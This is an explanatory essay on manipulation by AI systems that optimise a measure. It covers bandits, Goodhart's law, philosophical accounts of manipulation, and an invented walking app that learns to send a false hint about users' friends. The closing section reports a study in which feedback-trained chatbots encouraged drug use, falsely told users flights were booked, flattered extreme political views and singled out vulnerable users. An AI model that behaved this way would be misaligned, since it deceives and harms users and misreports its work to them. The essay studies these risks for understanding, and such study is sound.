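# When is it acceptable to manipulate people's behaviour with AI systems that optimise a measure?

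## What does it mean to steer people's behaviour with an AI system that optimises a measure?

Many AI systems are built to raise a number that often depends on what people do. An online shop wants more purchases, a video site more minutes watched, and a health service more steps walked. The organisation records this number, called the *measure*, and the system tests which messages, layouts or offers raise it. *Steering* means influencing what people do towards a chosen result, by whatever means. The word is neutral and applies both to a doctor's letter about vaccination and to a con man's tricks.

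Shopkeepers have steered customers since long before computers, for example by putting sweets beside the till, but a shopkeeper has to think of the idea first. A learning system can find a placement that works and use it on millions of people without anyone understanding why it works, or even noticing that it does.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe such systems as programs whose reward depends on a human user's actions. The program chooses what to show from a set of options, and the user's response determines the reward for that choice and supplies data for the next one. News recommenders, video games and fitness trackers all fit this description. What raises the program's reward may or may not be good for the user.

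### The loop

In practice the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator chooses a measure, usually something that a computer can record cheaply and often, such as a click.
2. The system shows different messages or designs to different people, at random to begin with.
3. It records what each person does next.
4. It shows more of whatever raised the measure and less of the rest.
5. It compares results across kinds of people (by age, say, or time of day, or past behaviour) and gives each person the version that worked best on people like them.

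Everything after the choice of measure repeats for as long as the system runs.

Engineers have several techniques for this. In an *A/B test*, the operator shows different versions to random groups, as in a clinical trial, and keeps the version that scores best on the measure. Google used such tests to choose among 41 shades of blue for its links. A *bandit algorithm*, named after the slot machine, moves people towards the better-performing version as results come in, while occasionally trying the others in case they improve. Bandits belong to a wider family of techniques called *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. Fuller forms also take account of rewards many steps ahead.

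Google's online advertising system, as Burr and colleagues describe it, combines what an advertiser will pay for a click with the estimated chance that a particular user will click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 and the chance is 1%, while another bids 50 cents and the chance is 3%. The first advertisement is worth 2 cents per showing and the second 1.5 cents, so the system shows the first. This simplified calculation doesn't include whether the user will be glad to have clicked.

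The main uses, with typical measures, are:

- shopping (purchases, revenue per visit)
- feeds of videos, posts and news (watch time, shares, comments)
- companion chatbots (days active, messages sent)
- gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app (rides accepted, hours worked)
- health (steps walked, doses taken)
- public policy (taxes paid on time, vaccinations)

### A walking app

In an invented example, a company runs a walking app with 40,000 users and wants them to be healthier. A phone cannot record health, so the company records steps. Its measure is the share of users who walk at least 8,000 steps on the day after a message. It splits the users at random into four groups of 10,000.

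| Message | Share who walked 8,000 steps the next day | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1,800 |
| A fact about walking and health | 20% | 2,000 |
| A reminder of the user's own goal | 23% | 2,300 |
| A false hint that the user's friends are disappointed | 26% | 2,600 |

The false hint beats the goal reminder by three percentage points. With groups this large, that is about five times the typical chance difference, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The system switches all 40,000 users to the false hint. If the rates hold, about 10,400 people will walk their 8,000 steps each day, compared with 9,200 with the goal reminder.

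A person or a language model had to write the hint as one of several candidates, but after that nobody had to decide to deceive anyone. The database records a 1 for each person who walked and a 0 for each person who did not. A woman who remembered her goal and went out gladly gets the same 1 as a woman who went out because she thought her friends were ashamed of her. Because the measure does not record why people walked, the hint does not score lower for deceiving them.

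The hint also goes to many people whose results it does not change. About 18 in 100 would have walked 8,000 steps without any message, and 74 in 100 fall short even with the hint. If the hint puts nobody off walking, it changes the recorded result for 8 people in 100. The other 92 receive a falsehood about their friends that does not raise the measure.

Real systems of this general kind are in use, though without the false hint. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent daily personalised messages to 84,764 users of a health app over 12 weeks. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) is even closer to the invented case. The study randomly assigned 13,463 consenting users of Google's Fitbit app to four groups. One group received no study messages, one received random messages, one received messages that followed a fixed rule based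 on a survey, and one received messages chosen by a bandit algorithm.

The algorithm had twelve options each day: six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, at either of two delivery times. It worked from facts about the person, including age, weight and recent steps. On some days it took the option with the best predicted reward and on others it drew one at random, so as to go on learning. The reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the message,

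r = (y − y₀) / y₀,

where y is the number of steps the person took and y₀ is that person's average for the same kind of day before the study. Someone who usually walks 5,000 steps and now walks 5,500 yields a reward of 0.1. Each week the team retrained the model on all the results so far.

This system differs from the invented app mainly in its list of messages. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the roughly 155 messages and checked the ones a language model had drafted. The system could not send a false hint because the list contained none. If the list had included a false hint that produced more steps, the reward formula would have favoured it. Lee and colleagues propose that future versions explore using AI to write messages for each individual. A person can read through the current list, but messages written this way could go out without anyone having read them.

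### The gap between a measure and what it stands for

The walking app uses steps as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for health, much as a video site uses watch time as a proxy for enjoyment. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

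This can happen in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, describes two that bear on the walking app. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so picking the top scorer partly selects for the difference between them. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get some tall people who play badly. In *extremal* Goodhart, hard optimisation leads to conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The walking app looks like an extremal case. More steps probably do go with better health and more satisfaction among people who walk for reasons of their own, but the evidence for that link did not include people who walk because of an invented reproach.

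In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express the law mathematically. They write the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ, and examine what happens to G among options with increasingly high M. An option can score well on M because it serves the goal, or because ξ is large and negative, meaning that M greatly overstates how well the option serves the goal. If huge discrepancies are rare enough, high scores still come mostly from serving the goal. But if the discrepancies have a long tail, so that enormous ones occasionally occur, they can account for most of the highest scores. Optimising M further is then either useless for the goal (the *weak* form of the law) or harmful to it (the *strong* form).

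Neither outcome is inevitable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the measure stays informative however strongly it is optimised, and the goal rises with it. The walking company cannot tell from step counts which case it is in. It would need other information about its users, such as how they feel about the messages or whether they are still walking a year later.

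The Fitbit trial may contain a mild example of this. The bandit group's lead over the group without messages fell from about 296 steps a day in the first month to about 210 in the second. Lee and colleagues suspect the lead shrank because the reward counted only activity in the next 24 hours, not whether people stayed active in later weeks. But people may also have just grown tired of the messages.

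The dispute over feeds is about what their measures are a proxy for. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how platforms came to infer what users like from dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item), completion, shares and comments. These signals are plentiful and reflect what people do rather than what they say. It is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours material that holds people's attention but that they do not value afterwards. The question may hardly matter to the platform, since longer viewing brings in more advertising revenue, as *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes. Watch time can be an excellent proxy for revenue even when it is a poor one for the viewer's good. A click shows only that an item was tempting enough to click, but Burr and colleagues complain that the technical literature often treats "more clicks"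 and "more relevant to the user" as a single aim.

*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece by academics on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same complaint more angrily. It objects to calling people's behaviour their "preferences". For example, a recovering alcoholic may well look at advertisements for alcohol without wanting to see more of them.

Chatbots can have the same problem. Developers commonly train them with a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of. *CHASE* (2026) cites research in which continuing to optimise for this predicted approval eventually made performance worse by a separate standard. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits the difference between the reward it receives and what its designers intended.

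### Kinds of influence

The gap explains how a well-meant system can end up sending the false hint. Explaining what is objectionable about the hint also requires distinguishing between ways of influencing people.

- *Rational persuasion* offers true information and reasons that the person can weigh, as the health fact does.
- A *nudge* changes how options are presented, and so alters choices, without removing options or changing their cost much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging.
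- *Manipulation*, in a working sense, is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works by misleading, pressing on weaknesses or going around a person's judgement.
- *Coercion* is influence by force, or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. An insurer that threatened to cancel a sick customer's only cover unless she walked would be coercing her.

On this account, the false hint is manipulation because it misleads people and plays on their fear of disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, and one of them, convincing someone that her friends will scorn her choice, is very similar to the false hint.

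Other cases are harder to place. The goal reminder is true and points to a reason the user already accepts, so it looks like persuasion, but its timing and prominence are those of a nudge. Some nudges may also be manipulative. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Both figures are accurate, but the choice between them can sway the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, and about how to define manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, locates it by reference to rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

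Writers also define coercion and nudging differently. Burr and colleagues call an unskippable advertisement a mild form of coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which hardly describes such an advertisement when the viewer can close the page. Burr and colleagues also call it nudging when a system targets a user's biases to the user's detriment, whereas Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, meant influences that help people choose better.

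We can't tell whether an influence is wrong just from knowing what kind it is. On one family of views that Kiener describes, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even though the threat is legitimate.

### Legal and moral permission

Whether the company *may* send the false hint is both a legal and a moral question. An act is legally permitted if no statute, court ruling or regulation in force in that place forbids it. It is morally permitted if doing it would not be wrong, whether or not it is legal. The two answers often agree, but not always. Breaking a promise to visit a sick friend is usually wrong but almost never illegal. A law can also forbid something harmless because a simple rule is easier to enforce than a subtle one.

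While the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, it proposed to ban AI systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques or exploit the fragility of vulnerable individuals, where harm could result. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* argued that subliminal messages have little proven effect, while everyday personalisation can exploit measured differences in people's psychology and would escape the ban. It also argued that the law should recognise lost time and lost autonomy as harms. These objections assume that manipulation can be legal and still wrong. The walking app's hint is an example. It isn't subliminal, because the user reads every word, so the proposed ban would not have covered it when the user was an ordinary healthy adult. The company would still have had to ask whether it should lie to her about her friends.

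## Which kinds of influence are manipulation, and can a system manipulate without intending to?

The working definition of manipulation covers misleading people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. It is good enough for recognising most cases, but it doesn't explain why such different tactics share a name or how to classify borderline ones. Philosophers have proposed accounts that try to answer these questions. Nearly all of them correctly count it as manipulation when Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, tricks a husband into believing that his wife is unfaithful, but they differ on nagging, nudges and machines.

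### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defends the simplest account, on which manipulation is hidden influence. On this account, manipulating someone means influencing them in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The paper defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions.

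The account works best where an influence would stop working if people noticed it. A patient who realised that the surgeon had picked the 90% survival figure for its effect could think about the 10% who die instead. Many more cases involve software. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, imagines a canteen that rearranges its food for each person who walks in. This would be hard in a physical canteen, but apps and websites do it all the time, and people rarely notice because they focus on what they are using a familiar tool for. In one of Susser's real examples, when the step-counting app Garmin Connect detected that someone had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the drop beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. A user could easily mistake the advertisement for health advice.

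Guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so terrible that she cancels. He manipulates her without hiding anything. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds an online version. A woman who works in digital marketing notices, as she nears 30, that more and more of the advertisements she sees are for baby products. She knows exactly why and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

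Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, into a relapse to beat her to a promotion. W. Jared Parmer replies, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), that this looks more like coercion, since the colleague has so little control over her desire to drink. But that reply doesn't apply to Janice, who could have gone to New York.

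Some philosophers have argued that manipulators hide their aim, even when the influence itself is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes the aim entirely clear.

Klenk also has a more general objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on customers' pride would be manipulating only the customers who don't notice, though he does the same thing to all of them. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target, and that it encourages the wrong remedy, training the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them. This objection is weaker than the guilt trip example. "Persuade" also implies success, and it isn't odd to say that the same speech persuades one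 listener and not another.

But giving up the account means that secrecy no longer distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which can be open, as when a robber wants the victim to see the gun. Klenk sees a dilemma about open manipulation. If the target goes along willingly, it is hard to explain what was wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, she seems to be a victim of coercion.

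### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. On this account, lying is the special case that concerns belief. Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the shortfall is typically not in the target's interest.

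Iago is a clear example of this. He plants a handkerchief to mislead Othello, who comes to believe something false and feel a jealousy that his wife's conduct doesn't justify.

Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standard determines whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle argued in 1996 that the manipulator tries to instil a state of mind he himself regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna holds that the state has to be faulty in fact. The difference seldom matters between people, since con men usually know that what they say is false. It matters a great deal for software, because only Hanna's version could apply directly to a bandit algorithm, which doesn't regard anything as faulty.

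The difficulty is that some tactics seem manipulative even though they involve no trick. A man might truthfully warn his girlfriend that he will sulk all week if she goes out, and she may feel exactly as annoyed and worried as the situation warrants. It still seems natural to say that he is manipulating her.

For cases like that, *pressure* is a better description. In a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but agrees because they feel intimidated and want to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation and place it between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which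 exerts a great deal.

Pressure doesn't explain all manipulation either. A house seller who chats about the view so that the buyer won't look at the damp patch isn't pressuring anyone. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this, and claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

One could join the two, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The working sense is a definition of the same type. It covers the cases well but doesn't explain what a lie and a sulk have in common. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is a mixture of deception and coercion, but the damp patch and the sulk each involve almost entirely one or the other.

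### Mistakes and reasons

Noggle proposes in a 2025 book that in both trickery and pressure, the manipulator gets someone to make a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty state of mind, and in pressure it is *akrasia*, or acting against your own better judgement. The girlfriend who stays at home because she can't face the week of sulking still thinks she ought to go out.

The intimidated patient is a difficult case for this account. He may reasonably think that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking a pill a day. He would then be acting on his own judgement and making no mistake, although the doctor has still pressured him. Noggle would have to identify a mistake or deny that this is manipulation. Discussing his own theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that it remains to be seen whether people will find the claim about akrasia convincing.

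Massimo Renzo (2025) instead argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The false hint fits this account well. The user may have excellent reasons to walk, but she walks because she wrongly believes that her friends are disappointed. Renzo also denies that manipulation bypasses the mind. The hint works only because the user reasons from her friends' supposed disappointment to the decision to walk.

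It is hard to say which reasons count. Suppose a woman has decided she would rather spend her evenings reading than walking. If her reasons are whatever would in fact be good for her health, the hint moves her towards what she has reason to do, though in the wrong way. If they come from her own considered priorities, the hint moves her away from what she has reason to do. Renzo's word "intentionally" causes a separate problem, because no one at the walking company set out to interfere with anyone's reasoning.

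### Carelessness

Klenk drops both secrecy and the wish to lead anyone astray. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

1. he aims for another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator of this kind wants a result and would use the same method even if it showed the other person no reasons. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false.

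One of Barnhill's examples fits the account well. A homeowner bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will feel warmly about the house. The owner says nothing false and doesn't hide the smell. But the smell isn't a reason to buy the house, and the owner doesn't care whether it is.

The drawback of this account is its breadth. It counts a mother as manipulating a small boy if she promises him chocolate tomorrow for going to bed now, and a school board as manipulating pupils if it moves healthy food to a better spot in the canteen. Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, accepts both results because he uses the word neutrally and thinks that manipulating a child is often fine. However, the promise of chocolate also seems to give the boy a good reason to go to bed.

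The indifference account may also be too narrow. Gorin imagines a man who gives someone sound arguments and sensible advice for two months so that she will trust him when he lies to her. Parmer, writing in Jongepier and Klenk, points out that the man relies on his reasons being good, so he isn't indifferent to their quality. Parmer concludes that deception about the man's purpose explains the case better than indifference does.

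### Doing without a definition

After several decades of counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation by necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen, in his 2025 book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, treats it as a cluster of cases united by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. How well the metaphor fits an influence depends on how many of certain features the influence has and how strongly it has them. The features include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, departure from what one would expect in the situation, and an intention to influence in this mechanical way. No feature is essential, and manipulation has no sharp boundary.

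This explains why people often argue about nudges but rarely about Iago. It also means that the account often doesn't settle the cases people argue about. Cohen's account is also broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it includes calming a shy person's insecurities by means other than reasons so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

Sophie Gibert argues that ethics doesn't need a definition of manipulation. Barnhill, who had offered one in 2014, wrote in 2022 that it is often more useful to find the particular feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The walking company could follow this advice by asking whether it may tell users falsehoods about their friends, which it can answer without defining "manipulation". The advice is less useful to someone writing a rule for systems whose tactics nobody has seen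 yet, because she can't list the troubling features in advance. Cass Sunstein's compromise, for legal purposes, is an approximate definition that picks out the forms of manipulation worth regulating.

### The walking app under each account

Suppose that, besides the three messages it tested, the walking company tries nagging the user with a notification every hour until she has done her 8,000 steps, and that the notifications are openly meant to wear her down. The accounts imply roughly the following verdicts.

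| Account | Health fact | Goal reminder | False hint | Hourly nagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if its timing works unnoticed | Yes, until she finds out | No |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake | No | No | Yes | If she gives in against her better judgement |
| Interference with reasons | No | No | Yes, if someone intends it | Perhaps, if someone intends it |
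| Carelessness | Yes, if chosen only for its score | Yes, if chosen only for its score | Yes, if chosen only for its score | Yes, if chosen only for its score |
| Cluster of features | Far from manipulation | Near the border | Clear case | In between |

The false hint can be classed as manipulation on every account, because it both deceives and frightens people. The nagging pressures people without tricking them, so it counts as manipulation on accounts that define manipulation as pressure but not on those that define it as trickery.

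The row for carelessness has an odd implication. If the system picks messages purely by their effect on steps, even a true fact about walking is manipulative when the system picks it. Klenk accepts this. He discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails new customers to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. This gives customers a reason to act. But giving reasons may just happen to be the most reliable way to get people to act. In that case, Klenk argues, the real aim was to maximise the action, and that aim crowds out trying to show people why they should take it.

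That seems too harsh on the health fact. The user learns something true and relevant, and she can weigh it as she likes, however it reached her screen. But Klenk has identified a danger in the process. A system that sends the truth only because it currently scores best will send something else if that later scores better.

Whether an influence is manipulative also depends on whose carelessness counts. In the Fitbit trial, the algorithm's only measure was steps, so it was careless in Klenk's sense, but the behavioural scientists who had written or checked every message it could send were not.

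### When nobody chose the tactic

The walking app's designers chose only the measure, and the system selected the false hint. If manipulation requires intent, it is hard to identify who did the manipulating.

Even between people, manipulation may require little intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it, and that a manipulator need not be aware of even that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who she feels neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. This seems manipulative, although Joan does not consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. Small children can also manipulate their parents before they can make elaborate plans.

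Unlike Joan, the walking app's bandit algorithm has no mind that could hold a motive it doesn't admit to; it works from predicted step counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out five answers to whether such a system manipulates people, and they differ on where responsibility lies.

#### No intention is needed

Amanda and Noel Sharkey hold a similar view about deception. They think a machine has deceived people if they come away from it with false beliefs, whether or not it intended to.

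It is too broad to count any influence that doesn't engage a person's reason as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post that draws on the paper "Manipulative Machines" by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and a craving for drink overwhelms him. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

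Pepp and colleagues address this by asking why the influence is there. On their account, a behaviour counts as manipulation if it tends to get around people's rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the explanation for the behaviour. The false hint meets the second condition because its effect on users explains why it is on 40,000 phones, whereas the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks as it does. An effect can explain a behaviour without anyone having planned it, just as some moths have eyespots on their wings because the spots startle birds.

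This is the best of the five tests of whether something is manipulation. Under it, the hint is manipulation and the health fact is not, because the fact doesn't get around anyone's judgement. It can also be applied without guessing what goes on inside the software. Its weak point is the phrase "rational decision-making", which brings back all the earlier disputes about reasons.

This account makes the algorithm the manipulator, but according to Cardiff University's post, companies are still responsible. Because the intentions of particular engineers no longer matter, companies have to take suitable precautions before they release such systems.

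#### Without intention, there is no manipulation

On this view, a system is a tool, and a tool can't manipulate people, just as a gun can't commit murder. So if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone, there was no manipulation, though the company may still be responsible for the falsehood and any resulting harm.

If manipulation requires intention, a company has a reason not to look at which message is winning, because it can then truthfully say that it intended nothing. It also gets harder to find a culprit as more people and programs are involved. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk, argue that when systems maximise engagement, the resulting manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement and can't be traced to any individual's intentions, explicit or implicit. If they are right, a strict requirement of intention would imply that nobody manipulated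 anyone in these cases.

Still, ignorance excuses the walking company only until someone there reads the results and sees that the hint is false. If that person leaves it running, the company is knowingly using a lie to make people walk.

#### Machines manipulate in a looser sense

Sven Nyholm, also in Jongepier and Klenk, thinks that being manipulative in the full sense is a moral vice, and that current machines cannot have vices or be blamed for them. But they can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way. A companion robot that appears to love its owner can play on the owner's needs much as a human manipulator would, without having any feelings or plans.

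Nyholm adds that machines rarely act alone. People design, monitor and update them and decide whether to keep using them, so it often makes sense to say that a team of humans and machines manipulates someone, even if the machine does most of the manipulating. Only the humans on the team can be held responsible for it. In the walking app, they include anyone who wrote the hint, set the measure or could have switched the system off.

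The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also puts Pepp and colleagues under this heading. Their chapter considers speaking *as if* machines could manipulate us, but the Cardiff University post maintains that algorithms literally can.

#### Carelessness is enough

If manipulation is careless influence, software seems especially prone to it. A system that maximises clicks, for example, aims at clicks and disregards the user's reasons. Klenk answers the objection that software has no real aims by arguing that it has states enough like aims for its behaviour to count as manipulation.

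He also argues, more ambitiously, that software can't intend to show people their reasons because it doesn't grasp what a reason is. On his account, it only picks up correlations, for instance that users aged 25 to 30 tend to be interested in travel. This argument is weaker now than when he made it in 2020, because a current language model can set out a person's reasons for and against an evening walk in as much detail as she could want. It is debatable whether that counts as grasping them, but the point about maximising doesn't depend on it. A model that could explain her reasons still won't do so if the measure rewards something else.

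Klenk wants investigators to establish what a system aims at and, through that, what its makers aim at. He suggests a company's business model as evidence. That seems right about responsibility, because a bandit algorithm is careless when somebody wrote a reward formula that includes only steps.

#### The designer's negligence is enough

The last possibility is that the fault lies with the designers alone. On this view, the app manipulates people if its designers did not take enough care to prevent this, even though they never wanted it to.

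This answer fits ordinary ideas about blame but is less convincing as an account of what manipulation is. Suppose two companies' systems send users the same false hint, though one company took every reasonable precaution and the other took none. On this answer, only the second company's users are manipulated, even though both groups read the same message and walk for the same bad reason.

Klenk distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice to that person explains it in the right way. Othello would be no better off if Iago were an android. If a bad dream had given him the same false belief, his story would still be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated. By that test, the users of both companies have a complaint if the lie wrongs them, and they can make it without knowing anything about the software's inner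 life.

So it is reasonable to use Pepp and colleagues' test to decide whether the hint is manipulation, and negligence to decide who is to blame. The walking company could have taken quite simple precautions, such as having a person read every candidate message, as the Fitbit team did, and checking the winning message before sending it to everyone.

### What researchers can test

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on systems that might manipulate people without their designers wanting it, and finds no agreed way to test for any of the four features.

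A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would raise the reward that the system gets in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a map with arrows running from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to its reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through some fact about the user, the system has an incentive to control that fact. For the walking app the path is short:

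message → what she believes about her friends → steps → reward

The company could have drawn this map before sending any messages. Real cases are harder because it is often unclear what belongs on the map. A person's beliefs, moods and preferences are not clearly separate from one another. A language model can also learn manipulative phrasing by imitating people who write that way, so examining the reward is not enough.

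The length of time over which a system collects reward also matters. A recommender can't get someone hooked with a single video, but one that plans over months might. Carroll and colleagues describe ways to weaken an incentive, such as restricting what the system can do or penalising it for changing people. Designers can also have the system optimise as though its outputs had no effect on, say, the user's mood, so that it doesn't search for ways to change that mood.

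A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would improve its score on the measure it optimises, but it may have too little data or training to act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues' notion of *intent* is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.

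One test of intent comes from Henry Ashton, who borrowed from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this test, the walking app's algorithm intends to increase users' steps, because it had other messages to send, can observe the step count, predicts the increase and receives the reward. It does not intend to give users a false belief about their friends, because it has no access to beliefs and makes no predictions about them. One would say roughly the same of a person who passes on a rumour because it gets a reaction and has never wondered whether it is true.

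Another test is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. An engineer could simulate users who ignore the hint. If the system drops it and finds another message that influences them, its behaviour depends on the effect. A bandit algorithm would easily pass this test. Applying Ashton's conditions to a large language model is much harder, because they refer to what the system foresees, which no one can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues put some hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models. The section "What do such systems do to people when they are tested?" covers the results of experiments that train models on people's reactions.

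*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is not a very good test, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and so can its designers. Asking can also give them the idea, since people tend to agree with what a researcher suggests. Researchers can instead measure how well users understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do next. A walker who could predict that the app will show her whatever message gets her out of the house would at least be on her guard. She might still go out, just as Janice would still have cancelled her trip.

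One proposal for defining *harm* is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. But it is hard to find out what would have happened without the action. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't show this, because people change anyway, often for the better. Someone who reads the news, for example, should end up with different beliefs. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss attempts to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without a recommender.

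The walking company could have found out whether the hint was doing damage that the step count doesn't measure, because it has a group of people who received no message. It could have asked them and the people who got the hint how they were getting on with their friends. It would still have to decide how to weigh a strained friendship against a healthier heart, and whether being lied to is a harm in itself.

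Outsiders can seldom run such tests on a system in use, because they need the owner's permission, and owners rarely give it when the findings could embarrass them. Most of the checking therefore falls to the companies. Carroll and colleagues insist that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe, however unpredictable it becomes.

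## What do such systems do to people when they are tested?

In the invented example of the walking company, the system ended up using a lie even though the company never set out to deceive anyone. Researchers have tested whether real systems behave like this, and how much it affects people when they do.

The two questions need separate numbers. *Propensity* is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* is how much it changes what people believe or do. Once the walking app has switched everyone to the false hint, its propensity is 100%, because every message it sends is manipulative. Its efficacy is only 8 percentage points, the amount by which the hint raises the share of people who walk 8,000 steps.

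### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up, without instructing them to deceive or flatter anyone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This is the same loop as the walking app's, with approval as the measure.

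The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

- In *therapy talk*, the user confesses a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gives a good rating if the chatbot encourages it.
- In *booking assistance*, the user wants a ticket but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating on hearing about it.
- In *action advice*, the user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the chatbot better for it.
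- In *political questions*, the user asks about a disputed topic in a way that reveals an opinion, and likes to hear it confirmed.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. In therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use and offered tips. When helping with bookings, it falsely told users that it had booked their flight, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from travelling ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). It left the drawbacks out of its advice about smoking, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme they were. Models from another family, Gemma 2, developed similar behaviour, including one about three times as large.

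The researchers had created users who rewarded bad behaviour, so one could object that they built this result in. They therefore made 98% of the users in the therapy conversations prefer honest advice, while only 2% still gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the 2% while giving everyone else proper advice.

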